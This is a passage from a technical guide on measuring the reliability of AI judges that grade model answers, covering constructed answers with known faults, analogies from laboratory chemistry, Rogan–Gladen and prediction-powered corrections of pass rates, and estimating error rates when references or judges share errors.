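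If the estimates for long tasks are on average twice the real times, a model's horizon in that range will be roughly twice as long as it should be. This would affect comparisons between models less, since all of them attempt the same tasks, but it could affect a trend over time more. If people overestimate a two-day task by a larger factor than a one-hour task, the horizon will appear to grow faster than it does, because newer models succeed at longer tasks, whose times are the most inflated.

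Measured times also need a documented procedure. A specialist who knows the software may finish a task in two hours that takes a capable newcomer ten. Leaving out people who gave up makes a task look shorter, because they would often have needed the longest.

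## Answers constructed to have a known score

Chemists can check an instrument on a sample of unknown composition by adding a known amount of a substance and measuring how much the reading rises. AgroParisTech's *Trueness*, a French university's teaching page, lists such additions alongside certified reference materials as ways to evaluate systematic error. Developers can test a judge similarly by adding faults or correct statements to an answer. They then know how the score should change without having a panel score the answer.

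### How much of an addition the instrument finds

Suppose an instrument reads 12 µg of lead per litre of well water. A chemist adds enough lead to raise the concentration by 10 µg per litre, and the reading rises to 21. The recovery is the share of the addition that the instrument finds:

recovery = (reading after the addition − reading before) ÷ amount added = (21 − 12) ÷ 10 = 90%.

This works whatever the water contained at the start. Let the instrument read *c* + *sx* when the true concentration is *x*. After an addition of *d*, the formula gives

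(*c* + *s*(*x* + *d*) − *c* − *sx*) ÷ *d* = *s*.

The constant *c* cancels, so recovery shows an error that grows with the amount of lead but not one that is the same for every sample. To find *c*, the chemist also measures a blank, which is water known to contain no lead.

To test a judge, the developer could take essays that miss three lines of a ten-line rubric and add sentences that satisfy those lines. If the average score rises by 2.4 points instead of 3, the recovery is 80 per cent. For a checklist judge with constant error rates, recovery equals 1 − (*a* + *r*), or about 90 per cent for the judge in Zhu's experiment. An answer that meets none of the lines serves as the blank.

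### A graded series of faults

Testing whether a judge's scores fall linearly as faults increase takes several versions of the same answer with different numbers of faults, because a single fault shows only whether the judge reacts at all. Results on real essays suggest why both ends of the quality range matter. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges marked essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their marks averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. Random errors in human marks can produce part of this pattern, because the essays with the highest marks include some that people overmarked. The study reports a check for this effect, which a constructed series avoids because the developer knows exactly how many faults each answer contains.

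Suppose an answer about the Peace of Westphalia contains four separate facts. The developer writes an error for each one: A changes the year, B a city, C a territory and D a country. The developer then makes five versions of the answer, which contain no errors, A, AB, ABC and ABCD. Each version keeps all the earlier errors and adds one, so the order from best to worst is certain.

If the score drops most when C is added, however, C may just be the worst fault. The developer can separate the two explanations by also inserting the faults in the orders BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that each fault is added once at every step. This takes 14 versions instead of 5. The judge should see each version on its own, in random order, mixed with some harmless rewrites. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) similarly combines edits that should reverse a verdict with edits that shouldn't affect it.

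Suppose the average scores are 9.0, 7.0, 6.0, 5.5 and 5.3. If the rubric has one line per fact, each fault should lower the score by exactly one point, and the judge clearly has a linearity problem. If the judge gives a single mark for overall quality, nobody knows how large the steps should be. The judge may be insensitive to differences between poor answers, or a fourth error may matter less in an answer that is already unreliable. Only the order of the versions is beyond dispute. Asking people to rate the faults helps only partly. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a nine-level scale of error severity, but the human ratings in its pilot study reliably distinguished only six levels.

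Even the order of the answers is known only if every edit makes the answer worse. In the paracetamol answer, changing "500 mg" to "1,000 mg" doubles the dose, but a second edit that changes "one or two tablets" to "half a tablet or one" restores it. Automatic edits carry a similar risk. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) used a program to edit good answers in four languages by dropping the final sentences, shuffling sentences, altering numbers, removing names or repeating sentences. The better answer is known "by construction", provided that the edit strictly lowers the quality. But dropping the last sentence of a wordy answer might improve it. The rule for removing names relies partly on capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, so it may find fewer names in those languages.

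### Faults that judges miss

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, ran an early large test of this kind. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then wrote faults into its answers, such as a wrong unit, a reversed fact or a missing step. Students reviewed the results. The final set had 1,884 answers that deserved a lower score and 516 with harmless changes. These are some of the results with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

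| How the judge scored | Writing faults missed | Factual faults missed | Reasoning faults missed | Harmless edits without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with an explanation | 57% | 54% | 25% | 71% |
| The same with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 33% | 96% |
| Comparison with the original answer | 26% | 11% | 4% | 63% |

With a rubric, the judge lowered its score less often for every kind of edit, including harmless ones. The rubric had only three levels, and one could argue that a few spelling mistakes don't justify a drop from 3 to 2, so that some of the "missed" faults are disagreements about how serious a fault must be to lower the score by a level. Using five levels helped only slightly. The judge also did badly when it only had to say which of two versions was better, a task that doesn't depend on the size of the levels. Even with the most detailed instructions, it failed to prefer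 the original in 42 per cent of factual pairs and 64 per cent of writing pairs.

The harmless edits showed that Llama-3-70B was marking harshly rather than detecting faults when it had the original answer for comparison. It gave full marks to only 1 to 5 per cent of the faulty answers, but also to only 13 per cent of the harmless rewrites.

Those judges are long out of date. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven newer ones, though not the latest, on 2,092 pairs. GPT-4o expanded a known correct answer into a short explanation and wrote a second version with an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the better version 97 per cent of the time, but only 86 per cent of the time when the fault was an omission. A separate set of 139 pairs with subtler faults was much harder:

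| Judge | All pairs | Invented facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the answers with invented facts, perhaps because the extra detail made them look more informative. The omission figures come from only 30 pairs, so the difference between 37 and 50 per cent could be chance. But a judge's overall accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether it detects omissions.

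These percentages also depend on who wrote the faults. For 200 of the questions, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new faulty answers from the same instructions. An automatic rating of subtlety barely changed (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.82), but every judge did worse, with drops of 22 to 40 percentage points on invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest drop, which may be because it is a stronger judge or because it finds its own inventions easier to recognise. The ranking of the judges hardly changed except on omissions. A developer can therefore use such a set to compare judges, but shouldn't quote "detects 90 per cent of errors" as a property of a judge.

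### When the construction fails unnoticed

A constructed answer has a known score only if the construction worked. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) reports a case in which the construction failed. The model DeepSeek wrote a faithful and a false answer about each of 500 Turkish encyclopaedia passages, and three judges had to pick the faithful one. One judge, GLM, picked correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent on an English benchmark.

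The result seemed reliable because the gap had already appeared with 50 passages. It also had a plausible explanation, since an earlier GLM model was trained mostly on Chinese and English. As a further check, Ballı had Gemini write the answers instead. GLM was then right every time, compared with 61 per cent of the time on a matching set written by DeepSeek, which suggested that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular.

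Then Ballı read some of DeepSeek's answers. None of the false answers was complete. About 81 per cent began with a filler such as "Of course" and broke off, 12 per cent repeated the faithful answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. The program had applied the same length limit of five tokens (words or pieces of words) to the judges' verdicts and to DeepSeek's answers, which is enough for "A" or "B" but not for a paragraph. With a separate limit of 300 tokens for the answers, 98.8 per cent were valid, and GLM's accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

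The set had no test oracle. Answers were labeled "false" only because a prompt had asked DeepSeek for a false answer, and nothing in the data confirmed that DeepSeek had written one. Neither a larger sample nor the change of author could reveal this, because both checks used only the judges' verdicts.

For contrast, Ballı built a small set of 50 Turkish sentences. A program changed the first number in 30 of them and deliberately left the other 20 unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original, character by character, identified all 20 unchanged sentences and flagged none of the others, without a model or a human reader.

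The comparison caught every skipped edit because it checks for identical sentences, and a skipped edit leaves two of them. The perfect result therefore doesn't estimate how many faults such a check would find in practice. If the program changes "more than 300 islands" to "more than 200 islands", the check would miss the fault because the sentences differ, even though the new one is still true. The two designs also differ less than they appear to, because the same comparison would have caught the 12 per cent of DeepSeek's answers that were copies, and a word count would have exposed most of the others, which averaged about two words.

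Word counts are in fact part of the protocol that Ballı proposes for answers written by a model. Before calculating any statistic, the developer should take each combination of author model, language and prompt and:

1. read 15 to 20 of the answers in full
2. report their average length
3. report how many copy the original answer, and how many open with a filler or have fewer than three words
4. repair or exclude the combination if the share of such answers reaches about 10 per cent.

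The number to read comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of the answers is faulty, the probability that *n* random answers include at least one faulty one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make this at least *C*, the developer needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For 99 per cent confidence, this gives 13 answers at a fault rate of 30 per cent and 44 at 10 per cent. At the lower rate, somebody who reads 20 answers would see no faulty one 12 per cent of the time. The protocol is good at catching a collapse like DeepSeek's but much worse at catching occasional failures. It also assumes that the reader recognises a faulty answer, which is much harder when the fault is a subtle legal error than when the answer stops after two words. Ballı acknowledges not having applied the protocol to the English benchmark.

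### Control samples that behave unlike patient samples

Even well-made constructed answers can mislead if judges respond to them differently from ordinary ones. Medical laboratories have the same problem with control samples. A reference material is commutable if instruments respond to it as they do to patient samples with the same amount of the substance. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) emphasise in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that commutability is a property of the material for a particular pair of measurement procedures. The same control can be suitable for one analyser but not another.

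Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment*, found two such failures in hormone tests. Organisers of laboratory comparisons make control sera by pooling human serum and adding hormones, stabilisers and a preservative. The researchers sent laboratories these controls and fresh, untreated serum, both with hormone levels measured by a reference method. The biases on the two kinds of serum were similar for most combinations of hormone and analyser, but differed too much for testosterone on Siemens's IMMULITE system and progesterone on Beckman's Access system. Results for four other combinations were inconclusive.

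Suppose an analyser measures patient samples correctly but reads 25 for a control whose true value is 20. The laboratory concludes that its results are 25 per cent too high and divides them all by 1.25. A patient whose correct result was 10 now gets a result of 8.

A grader that recovers the known scores of constructed answers may still misgrade natural ones. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* describes a similar problem in blood tests for tumour DNA, where laboratories may use artificially broken DNA as a control. The review warns that this DNA may perform well in the later steps of a test without showing how much natural DNA is lost during extraction.

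### Are inserted faults like natural ones?

Faults inserted to test a judge may be easier to spot than those in ordinary answers because they don't fit their surroundings. To test systems that review scientific papers, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had a model insert contradictions into the text. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions and found that 34 per cent didn't follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, although only 8 per cent sounded obviously AI-generated.

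A constructed fault can also look natural without being typical of real faults. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84 per cent of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the models' errors as more plausible than real ones. But more than two thirds of the models' programs had one of two textbook errors, a wrong condition or a wrong boundary. The students' mistakes were more varied, and 28 per cent of them fitted none of the named categories. A judge that does well on the textbook errors could therefore still do badly on the others.

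*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It compared how five models handled 282 artificial and 27 natural contradictions between documents. Results for the two kinds differed by only 0.038 and 0.004 on the two main measures, which run from 0 to 1. The study calls the two kinds equivalent, but its confidence intervals include differences of up to 0.2, and the models were answering questions, not judging answers.

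A developer can test commutability directly by copying the design of the hormone study. Suppose a judge accepts 10 per cent of 200 rubric lines that the developer deliberately left unmet, but 25 per cent of 60 lines that a careful panel found unmet in ordinary answers. The 15-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is probably real, which would mean the constructed answers make the judge look more accurate than it is. This test still requires a panel, but the panel grades far fewer answers than it would if it had to supply every reference value.

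### From questions with keys to open questions

Many constructed sets start from questions with answer keys, because the correct version is easy to establish. Developers who want to judge open-ended answers need to know whether results from these sets also hold for open-ended answers.

A judge's reaction to the order of two answers seems to carry over fairly well from one benchmark to another. Li and colleagues counted how often each of seven judges chose the right answer in both orders on six benchmarks, which cover both human preferences and questions with objective answers. The judges' rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 between benchmarks. Rankings by sensitivity to the content carried over only partly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the constructed pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led on JudgeBench, where the pairs test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. These correlations are between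 ranks, so they could stay the same even if every judge were less accurate on open questions.

Judges seem less stable on open tasks. When *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numbers on the scoring scale, scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100 in 19.9 per cent of cases on tasks that call for judgment and 11.8 per cent on tasks with verifiable answers. These figures measure how consistent the scores were and don't show whether they were accurate.

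Using an answer key during the check can also create a mismatch between calibration and measurement. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges separated correct from incorrect answers far more clearly when they had the key. The study therefore used ratings made with the key to define the ends of its quality scale, but the judges rated the experimental answers without it.

A judge's bias can also depend on answer length. Ballı found that DeepSeek usually chose plain text over a bulleted version when answers were a word or two long, but the bulleted version when they were longer. A developer who built a test from short factual answers would correct for the wrong bias when the judge graded longer ones. Constructed answers should at least match ordinary ones in length, format and subject, and the judge should have the same prompt and information as it has in actual use.

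### Who decides what counts as a fault?

Construction arguably only moves the judgment from the people who mark answers to the people who write the faults. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' study, students decided which changes deserved a penalty, and a different group might have decided differently. *MAWILE* (2026), which describes a tool for testing judges with such edits, makes the related point that a judge that stays stable under every edit may still be applying an incorrect rubric.

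The objection is partly right, but the remaining question is often much easier. People need a threshold to decide whether an explanation is clear, but not to decide whether deleting half of it made it less clear. The developer also chooses the edits and can leave out any that competent readers disagree about. How much this helps depends on the rubric line, as the paracetamol answer shows.

| Rubric line | Edit | What the edit establishes |
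|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | "500 mg" becomes "5,000 mg" | The line is unmet |
| Explains the risk clearly | Delete the warning about the liver | The line is unmet |
| Explains the risk clearly | "Damage the liver" becomes "cause hepatotoxicity" | Less clear to most patients, but perhaps still met |
| Shows appropriate empathy | Replace the sympathy with an insult | The line is unmet |
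| Shows appropriate empathy | Delete "sorry to hear about the pain" | Nothing, since one reader would give the point anyway |

Constructing answers with known scores works best for rubric lines that name a fact, a number or a required element, because a single edit can turn a met line into an unmet one. For clarity, constructed answers can be ranked, but only a few are certain to fail. For empathy, little more than the extremes can be scored with certainty. A judge that awards the empathy point to an insult is wrong on any reading of the line, but a judge that passes this test may still be far too generous with stock phrases.

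## Correcting a judge's score when the reference has errors

A good reference is usually too expensive to apply to every answer. A developer might have 10,000 chatbot answers, a judge that can grade them all overnight, and a panel of experts with time for 200. If the experts are right, the developer can use their 200 verdicts to estimate how often the judge errs and correct its overall pass rate. This simple correction goes wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the models it grades, or if the experts also make mistakes.

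### Correcting a pass rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They often apply a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction to AI judges, using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, or 1 minus its false-reject rate. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, or 1 minus its false-accept rate.

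The judge's pass rate is made up of the correct answers it accepts and the incorrect ones it accepts by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and accepts 62 per cent of a model's answers. The corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.60. As a check, if 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 540 of those and 80 of the 400 incorrect ones, which makes 620, or 62 per cent.

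The raw rate is only 2 points too high because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. For this judge they cancel exactly at a true rate of 67 per cent. A model with a true rate of 30 per cent would get a raw rate of 41 per cent, and one with a true rate of 95 per cent would get 86.5 per cent. As with the checklist judge, these errors shrink the measured differences between models.

The corrected rate is less precise than it looks. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

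[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where *p* is the observed rate over *n* answers, *t* the corrected rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The experts have labelled *m*₁ correct answers and *m*₀ incorrect ones. With 10,000 judged answers and 200 random labels, 120 of them for correct answers, the standard error is 3.5 points. The experts' own pass rate on those 200 answers would have a standard error of just under 3.5 points, so the judge has added nothing. The correction pays off mainly when a developer can reuse the labels for another batch of answers or another model.

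The correction can also produce impossible results. The corrected rate exceeds 100 per cent whenever the observed rate is higher than the sensitivity, and it is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-accept rate. In their study of constructed answer pairs, Li and colleagues corrected 35 accuracy figures and got 30 values above 100 per cent. For 28 of those, the whole 95 per cent interval was above 100, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The error rates in the formula probably didn't fit the quantity it was correcting. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates fell below zero because there were too few labels. One estimate of specificity relied on only three.

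*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction more carefully. It used a judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers. In a calibration set, the judge had correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper's confidence intervals allow for the uncertainty in both figures, which matters most when the observed rate is low. Given three errors in 94, the judge could be mislabelling anywhere from 1 to 9 per cent of dissimilar pairs as similar. If it called 5 per cent of all pairs similar, the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than 4 per cent.

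### Sharing one calibration between two models

Lee and colleagues show that reusing a judge's error rates for a second model is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Those errors could also depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose model B's wrong answers are more persuasive than model A's, so the judge's specificity is 0.70 for B and 0.80 for A, while its sensitivity is 0.90 for both.

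| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 55% |
| Observed pass rate | 62% | 63% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 61% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 60% | 55% |

The shared correction puts the worse model first. It could never have repaired the order, because when both models share the same error rates the formula reduces to

corrected difference = observed difference ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

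If the judge is better than chance, the divisor lies between 0 and 1, so dividing by it makes the difference larger and keeps its sign. Here, a false lead of 1 point grows to 1.4 points.

Fiedler (2026) examines this failure in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and proposes two diagnostics. One is the divisor itself, known as Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The other, Δ*J*, is the difference in *J* between the two models' answers. If a model borrows another model's error rates, the bias in its corrected rate is

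[true rate × Δsensitivity − (1 − true rate) × Δspecificity] ÷ *J*,

where each Δ is the model's own value minus the borrowed one, and *J* is the borrowed value. For model B this gives 0.45 × 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 6.4 points. With a *J* of 0.35 the same mismatch would cause twice the bias.

Fiedler's simulations compared two models whose true pass rates differed by 5 points. When *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw difference, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often.

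The same thing happened on real answers. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Two judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. According to the key, Gemma 3 was better by 4.8 points. These are the estimates of its lead, with 95 per cent intervals:

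| Judge | Raw difference | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Corrected with each model's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

The shared correction made a wrong result much less accurate, and its interval excluded zero. Separate corrections avoided this false certainty, but their intervals were too wide to be useful.

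Both diagnostics clearly indicated a problem. For Mistral Large, *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, with an interval that included zero. The judge rejected 25 per cent of Gemma 3's correct answers and 1 per cent of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because Gemma 3 may have reached the right letter through poor reasoning more often than Qwen did, and scoring against the key doesn't penalise poor reasoning.

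The diagnostics are less reliable when they find no problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and the intervals for Δ*J* included zero, but the shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (3.0 to 15.6). Small samples are part of the problem. In the example with models A and B, the difference in specificity would have a standard error of 6.6 points with 200 random labels per model, so a developer could easily miss the 10-point difference that reversed the ranking.

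A correct comparison doesn't prove that the judge is good either. On law questions, the raw difference with Mistral Large was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6, because the judge had greatly overestimated both models by nearly the same amount.

### Prediction-powered inference

If a developer has labels for the model under test, there is a better way to use them. Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's average score and adds the average error found on the labelled sample:

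estimate = average judge score on the unlabelled answers + average of (reference − judge) on the labelled answers.

Suppose the judge accepts 62 per cent of the 9,800 unlabelled answers. On the 200 labelled answers, it wrongly accepts 16 and wrongly rejects 12. The reference score minus the judge's score therefore averages (12 − 16) ÷ 200 = −0.02, which lowers the estimate from 62 to 60 per cent. The standard error of this estimate is 2.7 points, about the same as 330 expert labels would give without a judge.

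The simple version works badly for strong models. If 95 per cent of a model's answers are correct, the same judge misgrades 10.5 per cent of all the answers. The estimate then has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the 200 expert labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge's scores a weight, which is close to 1 if the judge tracks the reference well and close to 0 if it doesn't. A poor judge therefore does little harm to the estimate.

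PPI++ was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, but in the biology comparison it overstated Gemma 3's lead as 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. It also needs new labels for every model. Fiedler proves that if a developer borrows another model's labels and removes the resulting bias, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula and has the same weakness.

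### How many labels a judge can save

The number of reference labels a judge can save depends on the correlation *ρ* between its verdicts and the reference's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, even with unlimited judge scores, no unbiased method can make *n* labels worth more than *n* ÷ (1 − *ρ*²). They also prove that *ρ*² is at most one half when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Such a judge can therefore at most double the value of each label, saving no more than half of them.

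The result has four assumptions:

- Both the judge and the reference give yes-or-no verdicts.
- The labelled answers are a random sample of the answers that the developer wants to score.
- The method has to be unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the reference on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model is right.

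The last of these matters most. The judge in the example agrees with the reference on 86 per cent of answers from the model that passes 60 per cent, so the limit doesn't apply, although the best possible factor is almost exactly 2. For a model that passes 95 per cent, the judge's agreement is 89.5 per cent and the limit does apply. The best factor is then only 1.25, so using the judge saves a fifth of the labels. The judge rejects 135 of every 1,000 answers from this model, and 95 of those are correct.

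In tests on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found a factor above 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The proof doesn't depend on these models, which are now old. Letting the judge report probabilities helped somewhat, but the limit of 2 still holds for PPI in that case, under a similar condition on the judge.

A judge can exceed the limit if judging is much easier than answering, as when the prompt includes a reliable answer key. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises to 4. Weaker models also remain worth evaluating, because many companies use them to save money.

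### When the reference is wrong too

All of these methods treat the reference as the truth, although answer keys, test suites and expert panels all contain errors. Suppose that a judge and a reference are each wrong on 5 per cent of yes-or-no items. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent.

Suppose a judge and the reference are each right on 95 per cent of items. They agree on 90 per cent of items if they err on different ones, and on 100 per cent if they make the same errors. Agreement can therefore understate or overstate the judge's accuracy.

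With independent errors and a known reference error rate *e*, a developer can work backwards:

accuracy = (agreement − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*).

An agreement of 90.5 per cent gives an accuracy of 0.855 ÷ 0.90, or 95 per cent. An agreement of 100 per cent gives an accuracy of 106 per cent, which is impossible and shows that the errors aren't independent or that *e* is wrong. Moderate dependence doesn't produce an impossible result, so it can go unnoticed.

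Even with a perfect reference, high agreement would be weak evidence that a judge's scores are accurate. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the reference on 85 per cent of answers can still score a model 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could rank two models in the wrong order unless their true scores differed by more than 30 points.

A judge's answers are a particularly bad reference for models that are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, model C gets 5 right and model D gets 10, so their true scores are 85 and 90. C scores 95 against the judge's answers because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, while D scores 90. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses when every model gets right all the questions that the judge gets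 right.

Errors in the reference also distort the judge's measured error rates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the reference mislabels 5 per cent of each group, independently of the judge. The reference then rejects 95 of the 100 incorrect answers and 45 of the correct ones. A judge that rejects 80 per cent of incorrect answers (a true specificity of 0.80) and 10 per cent of correct ones would reject, on average, 80.5 of those 140 answers, so its specificity would appear to be 0.575. As the model being graded improves, mistakes make up a larger share of the reference's rejections, which lowers the judge's apparent specificity further.

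Errors in the reference distort the corrected pass rate less than they distort the error rates used to compute it. With labels from the same model's answers, both Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference estimate the pass rate that the reference would have given if the experts had graded every answer. For the model that truly passes 90 per cent, this is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86 per cent. If the developer knows how often the reference errs on correct and incorrect answers, a second Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true pass rate: (0.86 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.90 = 0.90. This works even if the judge and the reference share errors, because the second correction depends only on the reference's errors. Someone still has to measure those error rates, for example by having a more careful panel recheck a random sample of the reference's verdicts.

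### Estimating error rates without gold labels

Statisticians have also tried to do without a trusted reference. In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers who assess the same cases. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a version for two medical tests in 1980. Both methods use latent class models, which treat the correct verdict as a hidden category that influences all the observed verdicts. Applied to judges, they estimate the true pass rate, each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the probability that each answer is correct.

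For three judges, the model's prediction for the share of answers that all of them accept is

*t* × *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − *t*) × *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃,

where *t* is the true pass rate and *s* and *a* are each judge's sensitivity and false-accept rate. There is a similar equation for every other pattern of votes. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with a guess at the correct verdicts, estimates the judges' error rates from it, uses these to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

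The votes must supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two judges produce four patterns of votes, whose shares add up to 1, so they supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three judges supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter use two tests on two groups of patients with different rates of disease, which gives six numbers for six unknowns if each test has the same error rates in both groups. For judges, the groups could be the answers of two models, but each judge's error rates would then have to be the same for both models, which was not the case in Fiedler's biology comparison.

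*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to labels from only two models, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. Even with more judges, the method always has a second solution in which "correct" and "incorrect" are swapped. Ba and colleagues, who compared their risk score with the method, chose the solution that agreed more with the majority vote.

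The multiplication in the formula is valid only if the judges are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an answer is correct, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's. The method therefore attributes all agreement beyond chance to whether the answers are correct. Suppose a developer unknowingly enters the same judge three times, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, to grade a model whose true pass rate is 60 per cent. All three entries accept the same 62 per cent of answers and reject the rest. Three flawless judges and a true pass rate of 62 per cent would fit these votes perfectly, so the method would return those estimates.

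Different language models aren't copies of one another, but, like the judges on Ba and colleagues' panels, they tend to fail on the same items. Overlapping training data is one likely reason, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds shared architectures and reused prompts. Kohli (2026) measured the effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, with nine judges from seven model families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators served as the reference. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the number of independent judges that the panel was worth is

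9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

The panel's accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with the roughly 94 per cent expected from independent judges. Shared difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only 7 per cent of this gap. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found slightly more independence among ten open-weight judges, which together were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

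According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), if the independence assumption is dropped and the judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, the votes no longer determine a single pass rate and at best narrow it to a range. A developer can narrow the range further with assumptions about how the errors are related, but can't fully test those assumptions without gold labels.

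### Recovering only the ranking

Many developers mainly want to know which model is best, and finding that out takes less information than estimating exact pass rates. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) use geometry to work out when judges' scores alone are enough to determine the true ranking. They assume unlimited data, so the only uncertainty is about the judges.

With two possible scores, such as pass and fail, each model's observed pass rate lies on a line between the judge's pass rate for incorrect answers and its pass rate for correct ones. The closer a model's rate is to the second end point, the better the model. We can rank the models without knowing the end points, and a single judge is enough if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. If a judge may treat its own answers differently, we can still recover the ranking with at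 least two judges and four models.

With three or more scores, even a judge with constant error rates may not be enough. Suppose a judge scores two models' answers from 1 to 3:

| | Share of 1s, 2s and 3s | True average if the judge is perfect | True average if it gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 25%, 60%, 15% | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| Model F | 37%, 30%, 33% | 1.96 | 2.06 |

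Model F is better if the judge is perfect, and model E is better if the judge is too strict with middling answers. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which model is better. This is a good reason for a developer without gold labels to prefer rubric lines with two verdicts over a scale from 1 to 5.

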